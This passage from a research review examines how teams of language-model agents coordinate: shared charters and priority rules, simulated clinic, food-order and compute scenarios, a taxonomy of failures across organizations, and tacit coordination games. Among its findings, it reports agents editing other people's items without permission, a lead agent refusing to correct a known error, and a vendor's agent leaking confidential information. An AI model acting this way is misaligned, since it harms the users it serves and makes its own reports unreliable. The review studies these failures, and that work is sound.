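The charter comes closest to the proposed shared goal structure. All four agents had the same text, and no one was in charge. The charter required them to treat the fixes as one release, agree on an order within 15 minutes, and post it where everyone could see it. They had to rank the fixes by value per minute of machine time, and a fix that couldn't be ready in time had to give way to those that could.

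The charter helped Opus 5 in the hardest scenario, where its score rose from 65% to 81%. Sonnet 5's score rose only from 55% to 58%. In the two easier scenarios, the charter made little difference, and both models still scored below the coordinator.

The earlier charter did not define "value". The later version defined it as the harm to the user if the fix missed the release, divided by the minutes the fix still needed. It also barred agents from arguing that their own user's fix should rank lower because of technical details, such as whether the bug had ever reached a released version. With this addition, Opus 5 reached 100% in the hardest scenario, but Sonnet 5 reached only 59%.

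A clear definition of priority can still produce a bad plan. Suppose 60 minutes remain, and one fix is worth 6 points and takes 30 minutes, while another is worth 10 points and takes all 60. The first has more value per minute, but merging it leaves too little time for the second, so the team gets 6 points instead of 10. Agents still have to check which combinations of fixes fit in the remaining time.

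Both models exceeded 95% only in the version with the cut line. In that version, the lead's first post removed the last fix in the release manager's order, and the agent responsible for that fix had to leave the machine free for the others. With only a priority order, an agent can still start its checks in the hope that there will be room, and those checks can delay a more important fix.

In the hardest scenario, adding a lead with no further instructions lowered the score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Each figure comes from about 20 runs, so these results are somewhat more reliable than those for the priority order.

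With five runs per scenario, one bad run can lower a scenario's average by up to 20 points. The rule to drop the last fix also had inconsistent effects, raising Sonnet 5's average from 83% to 98% but lowering Opus 5's from 96% to 81%. The evidence supports the idea that a ranking plus a rule about who gives way can help, but it is too limited to show which combination is best. The teams with a priority order also had information from the release manager that the coordinator never received, so their higher scores don't show that teams are better than a coordinator.

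### A priority that agents knew but didn't follow

In the clinic, the agents had a written priority from the start of the day. An office memo instructed them to move a routine appointment whenever an urgent patient needed the slot more, and let the agent making the change decide this itself. The moved patient then needed a new appointment and a phone call.

One patient, Dennis Ashfold, takes the blood thinner warfarin and needs a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with it. In one version of the scenario, he phones only to move next week's test. Over an hour later, his daughter phones about her inhaler, reaches a different agent, and mentions that a dentist has put her father on an antibiotic. Someone has to connect the two calls to see that he may need a test sooner.

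When facts were scattered like this, teams did worse than the coordinator with every model. GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded for 57% of patients, compared with 93% for the coordinator. When patients gave all the facts in one call, teams succeeded for 93% and the coordinator for 97%. Most of the gap for this model seems to come from spreading information across agents.

Missing information explains less of Opus 5's failures. Of the patients Opus 5 teams failed when facts were scattered, 80% had at least one agent with all the relevant facts by the end of the run. For 57%, the agent handling the patient had those facts when it last acted. Opus 5 agents usually booked these patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative, such as the waiting list or self-care advice, but they also lacked information more often.

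Messages didn't reliably help. On the runs available for both kinds of team, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded for 81% of patients, compared with about 70% for teams with messages. Silent teams also did better with Qwen3.8-max, by about four percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra was the only model that did worse without messages, though only slightly, and its silent agents often stopped responding. The silent teams ran only five times per scenario, but the difference for Opus 5 is well outside the margin of error.

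Silent agents could still read and write notes on patients' records and see everyone's bookings, so the comparison is between a shared record alone and a shared record with messages. Sending a message ended an agent's turn, which may explain the result, because an agent could consult a colleague while its patient still had no appointment. Decker's simulated agents similarly lost time waiting for help that made little difference.

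Paliskara and colleagues then gave the team more detailed instructions. The strongest set had three parts:

- Before offering an alternative to an urgent patient, check today's booked appointments for one that can move.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Book the patient before ending the call or messaging another agent.

With these instructions, success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinator's, although the coordinator didn't receive the instructions. The instructions mainly added procedure, because the priority of urgent patients was already in the memo. For Opus 5, three different sets of instructions worked about equally well, and all three included the rule about checking booked appointments. A written priority seems to have been much more useful once the agents also knew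 what to do before giving up on it.

### Messages that arrive after the decision

In the personal assistant environment, a request can reach an agent and still have no effect. Four colleagues share a food order with a limit of $92. One of them, Darius, has celiac disease, but according to a note, he doesn't want the group to spend its budget on an expensive gluten-free meal for him. He wants two gluten-free side dishes so that the others can eat properly. An order that respects his request costs $91.90.

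Across the scenarios, the agent placing the order already had the request, or someone had sent it, in 94% to 99% of completed runs. But messages appeared only when an agent's turn ended, so the agent could place the order before seeing the request. It had received the request in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. When it had, it respected the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

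The researchers reran failed runs with different changes. Rerunning them unchanged succeeded in 45.5% of cases for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5, so a change has to beat these rates to count as an improvement. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. When software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, success rose to 73% for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5. When notes were attached to each person's items and each person's agent had to approve them, success reached 79% and 72%.

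In a separate set of runs, the researchers added house rules to every agent's instructions. Agents were not supposed to change another person's items without permission from that person's agent, or to order before everyone had something in the cart. With these rules, Opus 5 agents respected requests 58% of the time and Sonnet 5 agents 61%, up from 44% and 37%. But over 90% of harmful edits to other people's items still happened before the affected person's agent had sent any message.

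A software check on unread messages removes one way an agent could miss Darius's request, though it can't make the agent give the request priority. Similarly, in Heng's test of a limit on commands, displaying the count helped somewhat, and refusing further commands worked every time.

### When the agents belong to different organizations

Users in the same company can often agree to a common check or procedure. That is more difficult when their agents run on separate systems and hold confidential information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* presents a taxonomy based on more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, in which each agent had its own files and instructions and could reach the others only through messages. Some agents had the same aims, while others were negotiating against each other. The taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four groups:

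- Discovery and delegation. An agent doesn't contact others that could help, or passes on a task with its limits changed. Lead agents often asked for documents only when the task named them.
- Grounding and consistency. Agents act on different pictures of the situation or file records that disagree. One agent listed an expert report as "not provided" although another agent had it and nobody had asked.
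- Verification. An agent accepts a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and doesn't act on it.
- Conduct and fidelity. An agent acts against its own user's interests or breaks the rules, for example by revealing confidential information.

The researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents ran checks only when the system required them. Even agents that noticed errors often failed to correct them. In a simulated security incident, an analyst correctly identified the compromised computer and told the lead that it had isolated the wrong one. The lead refused to change course, and the analyst's final record still named the wrong computer in the field that counted.

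A shared record could reveal such contradictions, but someone would have to settle them before either agent could finish. Some agents did this themselves on a small scale. In a negotiation over cloud services, the buyer's agent listed every term it planned to file and asked the seller's agent to report any differences before it did. The two contracts matched. However, in 73 of 175 valid agreements, the two records matched but the agents had missed terms that could have improved the result for one side without hurting the other.

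Agents for different organizations also can't put everything in a common record. In a dispute over an outage, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about who caused the outage, which was a failure for the vendor that the group's score didn't reflect.

The researchers used software to label most of the runs and checked the important labels by hand, so they may have missed some failures. They also tested models with different agent software, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the software was responsible. The taxonomy is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

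### Who decides which goal comes first?

In most of the experiments where teamwork improved, someone had already settled the priorities. The release manager ranked the fixes, the clinic's memo put urgent patients first, and the compute lead could overrule the users' agents. For the compute jobs, Paliskara and colleagues also assigned the values that determined the scores.

The exact numbers don't seem to matter much. When the researchers rescored the same runs with 1,000 random sets of values, the coordinator beat the team in nearly the same number of scenarios. But every set kept the same order of priorities, so the test can't show whether Viktor would accept that his paper matters less than Nadia's launch review. Under the value rule given to the lead, giving a user nothing was even "a normal, defensible outcome", which is reasonable for the group's total but may not seem reasonable to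 that user.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents have in common:

- Singular governance: one organization controls all the agents and can set their priorities.
- Federated governance: several organizations accept common rules, which they agree on together or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace.
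- Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure, and no central body governs them.

The merge queue's release manager fits the first setting. If the four users worked for different companies, they would have to agree on the ranking or agree in advance to accept a mediator's decisions. Reid and colleagues count teams within one business as separate organizations if they have their own authority, so this problem can also arise inside a company.

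Agents may need to agree on what words mean before they can agree on priorities. In an example from the report, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July, even though both have the same record. The organizations have to define the units and date format together, just as the shop's agents needed to agree on the unit of `total`.

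Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint doesn't work for shared resources such as a pool of prepaid credits, because agents have the same incentive to be greedy as in the two-agent game about a computing cluster. They recommend that the shared system enforce quotas, charge for use or ration the resource. They drew on existing research and talks with companies, and didn't test these remedies on agents.

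Their explanation fits only part of what happened on the compute budget. Greed can't explain why so many agents never acted, or why Opus 5 agents left other users' jobs alone. Because the jobs started automatically, the team could waste its budget without any agent trying to take more than its share. Quotas would prevent overspending, but they wouldn't ensure that the budget was put to its best use.

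Equal quotas would give each of the four researchers 25 million tokens. Nadia could then finish 13 of her 40 jobs, and Rosa couldn't finish hers at all. Nobody would have to decide whose work mattered most, but the quotas would waste much of the budget's value. A ranking by need could do better if the users accepted it, though it would give each agent a reason to exaggerate its own user's need.

Open environments may have nobody to rank the users' goals or enforce a quota. Reid and colleagues advise organizations in these environments to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile, and either to restrict what their own agents can do or to rely on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. Agents could still publish their goals in a common record, but no one would have the authority to decide which goal takes priority.

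## Can agents coordinate without a written structure?

Agents that meet in an open environment may have no shared record. Agents with one owner might not need one if each could predict what the others will do, as experienced colleagues often do when they hand each other what they need before anyone asks. Researchers call it tacit coordination when agents make compatible choices without negotiating them. If AI agents were good at it, writing down goals and dependencies would often be unnecessary.

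### Shared understanding in human teams

Psychologists use shared mental models to explain how human teams coordinate tacitly. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) defines these as knowledge structures that let team members form accurate expectations about their task and adapt to each other. The models cover both the work and the team, including members' roles and skills. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) adds that members don't all have to know the same things. For example, Kate and Dan can make dinner together without both knowing how to make lasagna, as long as both know that it needs the pan and the mushrooms.

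To measure how similar the models are, researchers question each member separately. They might list the main concepts of a flight simulation game and ask each player how closely each pair is related. A program called Pathfinder turns each player's ratings into a network, and the overlap between the networks is the similarity score. In other studies, people sort cards, arrange actions on a map or fill in a questionnaire, which captures what they believe about the task but not how they connect those beliefs.

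DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 23 studies of this kind, covering 1,363 teams. After correcting for measurement error, the correlation between similarity and team performance was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Statistically, similarity accounts for about 11% of the differences in performance between teams.

Two other analyses cover team cognition more broadly, including how well members know who knows what. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2010) drew on 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues extended this to 107 studies with 7,778 teams in *Conditioning team cognition* (2021) and found a correlation of 0.35.

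A correlation can't show that shared understanding makes teams perform better. Capable people may learn the task correctly, which makes their understanding of it similar, and also perform well for other reasons. Success may also lead a team to settle on one way of seeing its work. According to Niler and colleagues, the earlier analysis found a stronger relationship in studies that weren't experiments, as one would expect if such influences account for part of it. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also deliberately left out accuracy, which is different from similarity. For example, the online shop's three agents could all wrongly agree that `total` is in euros.

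Niler and colleagues found that team cognition mattered less in teams whose members worked at different times (a correlation of 0.22) than in teams whose members worked at the same time (0.36). They had expected it to matter most when people work apart, because people then have to anticipate what they can't see. The lower figure comes from only six sets of results, and teams that work at different times often differ in other ways too, but the finding gives little reason to think that a common understanding can make up for a lack of contact.

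Similar mental models also went with better teamwork, such as coordinating and backing each other up, though the average correlation was only 0.22. It was 0.31 in studies that used Pathfinder to map how people connected concepts, and 0.05 in studies that ignored those connections. The connections may therefore matter for teamwork, and a goal structure similarly adds connections between the items on a to-do list. But the Pathfinder figure comes from just 116 teams, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against relying on comparisons between individual methods.

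### Plans in the head and plans on paper

A mental model is unwritten, so nobody can check it for errors or see when it last changed, and two people may not discover that theirs differ until something goes wrong. But it can include expectations that nobody would think to write in a plan, and using it takes no extra time.

*Planning and performance in teams* (Konradt, Nath and Oldeweme, 2023) combined 33 samples with a total of 1,885 teams and found a correlation of 0.31 between planning and performance. This is close to the figure for shared mental models, but it doesn't show that the two are equally useful, because the analyses cover different teams and planning together probably makes people's mental models more similar. Teams can also plan without a document. The correlation was stronger for tasks whose parts depended less on each other, which is surprising because managing dependencies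 is an obvious reason to plan.

People build mental models through training and experience, but a language-model agent often has to infer its partner's beliefs and intentions from a few messages. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) tested this in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, using transcripts of six conversations between a person searching a building and a remote director with an incomplete map. After each of 1,142 utterances, a model had to record what both people believed, wanted and had agreed to do. The models made systematic errors when the task required spatial reasoning, or when people hesitated and corrected themselves. Newer models may do better, but the searcher saw things that neither person mentioned, and no model can reliably infer those from the transcript.

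Instructing agents to maintain a shared mental model doesn't reliably help either. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave some agents guidance based on theories of human teamwork, and its effects depended on the task. They also asked agents after every action how they saw the task and their teammates' intentions, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Such a score can miss an important difference if two agents describe the shop's database in nearly identical words, but one says "euros" and the other says "cents".

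### Conventions that agents learn together

Before language models, researchers mostly studied tacit coordination in agents trained by reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and training makes rewarded actions more likely. If several agents train together and receive the same reward, they can develop conventions that no one designed or wrote down.

In Cat & Dog, a cooperative game from 2021, Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and sees only a light bulb, which Alice can turn on or leave off. Bob then guesses the animal, and the two share 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game with 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take half a point.

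Suppose for now that Alice can only use the light, and that Bob starts out guessing "cat" 55% of the time when it is on and 45% when it is off. When Alice sees a cat, turning on the light earns an average of

$$0.55\times 10-0.45\times 10=1$$

point, while leaving it off loses one. Training therefore makes Alice more likely to turn on the light for cats. This gives Bob more reason to guess "cat" when it is on, which in turn strengthens Alice's habit. Eventually they score 10 every time. If Bob had started with the opposite leaning, they would have learned the opposite convention and done just as well.

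But if Alice comes from one training run and Bob from another, they may lose 10 points every time, even though each is as capable as before and still does what worked with its old partner. The two driving models that had learned to pull over on different sides failed for a similar reason.

Zero-shot coordination is cooperation between agents that were developed separately and have never practiced together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier training methods for it. With *other-play*, from 2020, an agent must treat interchangeable options alike. Swapping the cat and the dog leaves the game unchanged, so the agent can't rely on a code that favors one of them. With *off-belief learning*, from 2021, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been random, so it doesn't read an agreed meaning into the light. Both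 methods lead Alice to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5 points.

These methods still require separate developers to agree on a training method beforehand, but the developers don't need to know which task their agents will face.

### Robots that agree without negotiating

Language models learn many conventions from their training text, so they might coordinate without practice. Sinishaw and colleagues tested this with the simulated robots that exchange rankings of their preferred goals once and then separately name a winner for any goal that two of them want. They used seven fairly small models and 100 maps, each with two to six robots and an equal number of goals. All the robots in a team used the same model.

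In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. The table shows the team's payoff, which is minus the number of steps until the last robot arrives, with a further penalty if the robots name different winners.

| | Robot 2 names robot 1 | Robot 2 names robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 names robot 1 | −8 | −10 |
| Robot 1 names robot 2 | −11 | −5 |

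Robot 1 is closer to G, but the team finishes sooner if robot 2 gets it. Both robots' models receive the same distances and payoffs, so each can calculate this and predict that the other will too.

The runs produced 8,511 conflicts, 82% of them between two robots. With five of the seven models, the robots agreed on a winner at the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and with the best, Gemma 4 12B, 99%. With the other two, both Llama models, they agreed 71% and 61% of the time. Two robots choosing at random would agree half the time.

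The researchers also tested a fixed rule under which the lowest-numbered robot wins. This rule never causes disagreement, but in the example it gives G to the wrong robot. With each of the seven models, teams finished 0.3 to 2.8 steps sooner on average when the models chose the winner than when the rule did. Teams using the two Gemma models took about 13.8 steps, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment. The robots failed to finish in 37 of 3,500 runs with the fixed rule, and in 9 of 3,500 when the models chose.

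Agreement didn't always mean efficient teamwork. Robots using Qwen2.5-VL agreed on 96% of conflicts, but they had more than twice as many conflicts as the Gemma robots because their initial rankings were so poor.

A better rule might have worked as well as the models. All the robots had the same distance data, so a short program could have picked the winner that let the team finish soonest and used the robots' numbers to break ties. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiment shows that models can often find a sensible answer without negotiating, but it doesn't show that they do better than a well-chosen rule.

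It also provides little evidence about large groups. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models played single games without exchanging information, told only that their partners used the same model. The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Two leading models consistently beat it in two-player games. Scores fell sharply with four or more interchangeable agents, especially when they had many options.

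### Conventions that the partner doesn't share

Hayler and colleagues gave language models nine small coordination problems, including Cat & Dog. In the prompts, the researchers told the models to expect separately developed partners and to choose strategies that would work well with them. In Cat & Dog, that strategy is to remove the wall.

Many models used the light anyway. In one game, each player made up a convention and assumed the other would share it. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then decided that a light would usually mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated a light meaning a dog as the natural convention and didn't consider declining to guess.

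Models still failed to coordinate when paired with copies of themselves. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 53% of games and lost an average of 0.75 points per game, although removing the wall would have guaranteed 5. Two copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 9% of games and averaged 4.5 points.

Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. The rest of the time it turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. The models seem to have expected a copy to find the same signal natural, but their own choices weren't consistent enough for this to work. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception because it always used the light for cats, so it could coordinate with itself.

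More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini did worse with more of it, because they more often assumed a convention that didn't exist. But more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy that the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking missed.

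The researchers also had models write programs that played both roles, then combined Alice from one program with Bob from another. Many programs relied on an ordering, but the orderings differed. Some matched the first animal, the cat, with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched the cat with "off". The alphabetical order of the animals also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

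Agents can coordinate more easily when one option stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people often choose the option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff, which he called a focal point. In one card game, the agents almost always agreed because they all matched the cards and actions in order. In another, models playing turn by turn used similarities between cards to give each other hints, and did as well as people.

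Coordination can be harder with two focal points than with one, however. In a game where both players had to choose the same lever, one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either choice is reasonable, but two players who choose differently fail to coordinate.

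### A general rule instead of a plan

Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of instructions to the prompts, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It tells agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or on roles that could just as well be reversed. All the agents receive the same text, but it contains nothing about the particular game. These are the shares of games that failed when two copies of a model played together:

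| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without and with the instructions | GPT-5.2, without and with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53%, 0% | 9%, 0% |
| Ten rounds of a similar signaling game | 4%, 0% | 16%, 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi: use an action to signal one's card | 23%, 5% | 10%, 18% |
| Brittle Bridge: cross without both being on the bridge for long | 14%, 30% | 10%, 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel: pass each other at a narrow point | 0%, 0% | 2%, 2% |

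The instructions worked perfectly in Cat & Dog but made agents too cautious elsewhere. Over ten rounds, players have time to establish a code early and use it for the rest of the game. Without the instructions, Grok averaged 96 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With them, both gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50. On the bridge, both agents sometimes waited for the other to go first. A 2024 video shows two Waymo cars with a similar problem, as each kept trying to let the other through a narrow gap. The instructions also helped little in most of the games in which the models wrote programs.

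An automated search later produced a shorter rule that worked better for Grok than the original. It tells agents to prefer actions that are "reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". In the shop, agent A would follow it by leaving `total` alone and adding a `total_cents` column, which is safe whether or not agent B knows about the change.

### Why the results differ

The robots had identical models and a shared description, but these advantages can't be enough, because two copies of Grok playing Cat & Dog had them too. The robots also had the same view of everything relevant to the choice, so each could reproduce its partner's reasoning almost exactly, whereas in Cat & Dog, Bob can't see what Alice sees. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test teams with different models, which would probably agree less often.

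The robots also had an obvious focal point, because one agreement in the example was better for the team than the other. Both codes in Cat & Dog are equally good, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one, and the models chose between them for several incompatible reasons.

Finally, a mismatch did less harm. Suppose tacit coordination is worth $W$ if it works and $L$ if it fails, and a safe alternative is always worth $S$. If it works with probability $p$, it is better than the alternative when

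$$pW+(1-p)L>S, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{S-L}{W-L}$$

In Cat & Dog, $W$ is 10, $L$ is −10 and $S$ is 5, so Alice should use the light only if Bob is more than 75% likely to read it correctly, but with an unknown partner the chance is about 50%. In the robot example, success is worth −5, the worst mismatch −11, and the lowest-number rule −8, so the robots need to choose the better winner only half the time for tacit coordination to beat the lowest-number rule. They could also see that they had disagreed and try again, while a wrong guess by Bob ends the game.

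### When tacit coordination is enough

Agents can probably do without a written structure when several conditions hold together:

- They have the same current information about the choice.
- One option stands out to all of them, either because it is clearly best or because they have learned the same convention.
- They notice a mismatch quickly and can correct it without much harm.
- Only a few agents have to agree.

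The shop's agents meet these conditions for some of their decisions. If the existing code always writes prices as "€19.99", agents B and C will probably both copy that format, and a test that runs their work together would soon reveal a mismatch. The change to cents does not meet them, because only A knows about it and the error appears after customers have seen the wrong price.

Writing information down also often takes little effort, so by the rule that Tambe's helicopter pilots used for messages, A should leave out a note about the unit only if B is almost certain to get it right anyway. The silent teams in the clinic managed well without messages, but they still had the patients' notes and everyone's bookings in writing.

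## When does a shared structure make things worse?

Agent A can note the unit of `total` in a moment, but a full record of goals and dependencies takes far more effort because agents have to write, read and update it. The record can do harm if it is outdated. It can also spread a mistake to the whole team, reward agents for misstating their needs, or help a team reach a goal it shouldn't pursue.

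### When one agent does better than a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In decentralized teams, agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with messages between peers. The study covered 260 combinations of team, benchmark and model, with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget for each kind of team. The table shows how much the average success rate changed when a team replaced a single agent.

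| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so the kind of task mattered much more than having a team. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Every agent could already see the inventory, and looking up the recipe took no time, so dividing the work only added messages. Financial analysis is easier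 to divide because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news.

A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, compared with 28 for a centralized team and 44 for a hybrid one. The total budget was fixed, so the agents in a team had less left for thinking in each turn.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This result held up best in their statistical checks, though the office tasks were a partial exception. The models are all more than a year old, and two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks per combination. The study varied which agents could message each other but did not test a written record of goals. Such a record might save some messages in a long project, but in a three-step task it would give the agents more to read.

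In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could replace a team whose members all use the same model. The single agent played every role in turn, in one conversation. With workflows from their own automatic design method, it matched or slightly beat the team on all six main benchmarks and cost an estimated 20% less. With workflows from an older method, it cost about 35% less but did worse on some tasks, for example by 3.7 points on questions that require combining several documents.

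If the roles take turns and can see the same history, the model receives the same text whether one agent or several play them, so it should give the same answers. In the online shop, one agent doing all three jobs would see its earlier change to cents in the conversation when it wrote the interface. The argument doesn't apply to agents that work for different users, hold private information or need to work at the same time. The experiments mostly used GPT-4o mini, on tasks much smaller than a software project.

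Teams can look better than they are because they get more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyzed nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single attempt by one agent, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single agent could try several times and combine its answers, usually by taking the most common one. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate attempts 74.7%.

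The comparison is even less favorable to debate if the single agent gets the same number of tokens. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest messages. If answers make up a share $r$ of the tokens in one attempt, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate attempts. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 1/2$, that is 20 attempts. With 16 agents it is 152, mostly because every agent reads 15 messages.

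Defenders of teams can reasonably object that common benchmarks consist of short questions that one agent can answer alone, so they can't show whether a team's structure helps (*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, 2026). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents start with the same information, messages can't add any and are only another way of using computation. Messages can add information only when agents know different things, as they do in the shop. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams with equal budgets for reasoning, but they expect teams to become competitive when one agent makes poor use of a long context.

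### How possible dependencies multiply

Every pair of agents might have a dependency, so a team of $n$ agents has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs to consider. Each agent can pair with $n-1$ others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Four agents form 6 pairs, eight form 28 and sixteen form 120. Making the team four times as large therefore creates 20 times as many pairs.

Sixteen agents can consult one shared record instead of each other, which reduces the number of conversations. But someone still has to check every pair of agents to find those that need to coordinate, even though most won't. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, so if checking a pair takes a minute, they need two hours of checking before they start, and more checking whenever the plan changes.

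Dividing the work into modules limits this growth. Suppose the sixteen agents form four groups of four, and each group deals with the others only through a published interface. The groups contain 6 pairs of agents each, or 24 in total, and the four interfaces form another 6 pairs, so the team has 30 pairs to check instead of 120. Each agent needs to know the details of its own group's work but only the interfaces of the other three groups.

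This works only if the interfaces include everything that other groups rely on. If the shop's database group publishes the name of the `total` column but not its unit, the website group will still display the wrong price. It would be safer to assign the schema and the code that reads it to the same group. A module boundary in the wrong place can hide a dependency, because agents on each side have a reason not to examine the other side.

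Some evidence suggests that teams have an efficient size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents developing web applications, found that tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. Total token use kept growing, however, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the product, so this doesn't prove that eight is best. Kim and colleagues found that the best size depended on the model. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while some teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

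### One mistake that reaches everyone

If the record wrongly lists `total` as being in euros, all three of the shop's agents will probably get the unit wrong. Suppose that without a record, each agent independently has a 10% chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one does is 27%, but the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. If they all rely instead on a record that is wrong 2% of the time, mistakes become much rarer, but the chance that all three are wrong rises to 2%.

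A shared mistake is also harder to notice. If agents B and C disagree about the unit, a test that combines their work will probably fail and prompt someone to investigate. But if both follow the same wrong entry, their work is consistent and the test can pass despite the error. A record is usually still worth having, but its most important entries need to be checked against something outside it. For example, an agent could read a few prices from the real database before anyone relies on the stated unit.

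Asking a second agent to review the entry helps less if both run on the same model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues give two reasons in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Conformity bias requires communication between the agents, but monoculture collapse could happen without it.

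Anthropic's agents often made the same choices, and not only in the case where 18 out of 30 chose the same branch name. Agents free to write any short fiction they liked repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to build something impressive, more than half of its agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies.

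The evidence that mixing models helps is weak. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralized ones did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the stronger model, while the decentralized ones did 2 points better. These tests measured accuracy, not how often agents made the same mistake, so mixed teams might still be better at catching errors in a record.

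Having an orchestrator check the work seems more promising. In the same study, agents in centralized teams overlooked an established fact in 8% of cases, compared with 24% for independent agents, and contradicted themselves in 9% of cases, compared with 17%. Errors multiplied an estimated 17-fold among independent agents and about 4-fold in centralized teams, but both figures come from the extra text that agents produced when coordination failed. When errors were measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as a single agent.

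### Facts that never enter the record

A record can also mislead a team by leaving out facts. In hidden-profile tests, such as Anthropic's test with job candidates, groups often choose wrongly even though their members collectively have all the facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* investigated why. In one task, four agents choose where to send people during a flood. They all know that the western city has hotels with supplies, that the eastern town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the northern hill. Only one agent knows that the river almost reaches the bridge to the west, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two know about a supply truck and a fire that block the tunnel to the east. The hill is the right choice because people can still reach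 it by road.

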